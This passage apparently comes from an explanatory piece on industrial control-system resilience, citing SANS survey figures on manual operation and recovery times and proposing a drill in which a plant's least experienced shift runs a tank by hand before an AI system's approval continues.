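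The question was about operating without central SCADA or DCS control, which is much harder than operating without an AI. The 15% is therefore a warning about what happens when the fallback also fails, not a measure of how many plants depend on AI. It's also based on self-assessment. In a 2023 SANS Institute survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation, but having one doesn't mean a plant can run safely by hand for two days.

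Security leaders were more optimistic than the practitioners. All the leaders who answered expected their plants to keep running if their office IT were completely compromised, though they were a smaller group and answered a different question.

SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). Among organisations that tested annually and included control systems in their recovery plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Better-funded organisations may be more likely to do both, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

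A drill should include people who don't usually take charge. In the same survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe risk. At the station, the least experienced shift could try to keep the tank level between 30% and 95% for a day, using the separate gauge and the manual pump switches. If it can't, the AI's approval should lapse until the shift has practised and passed.
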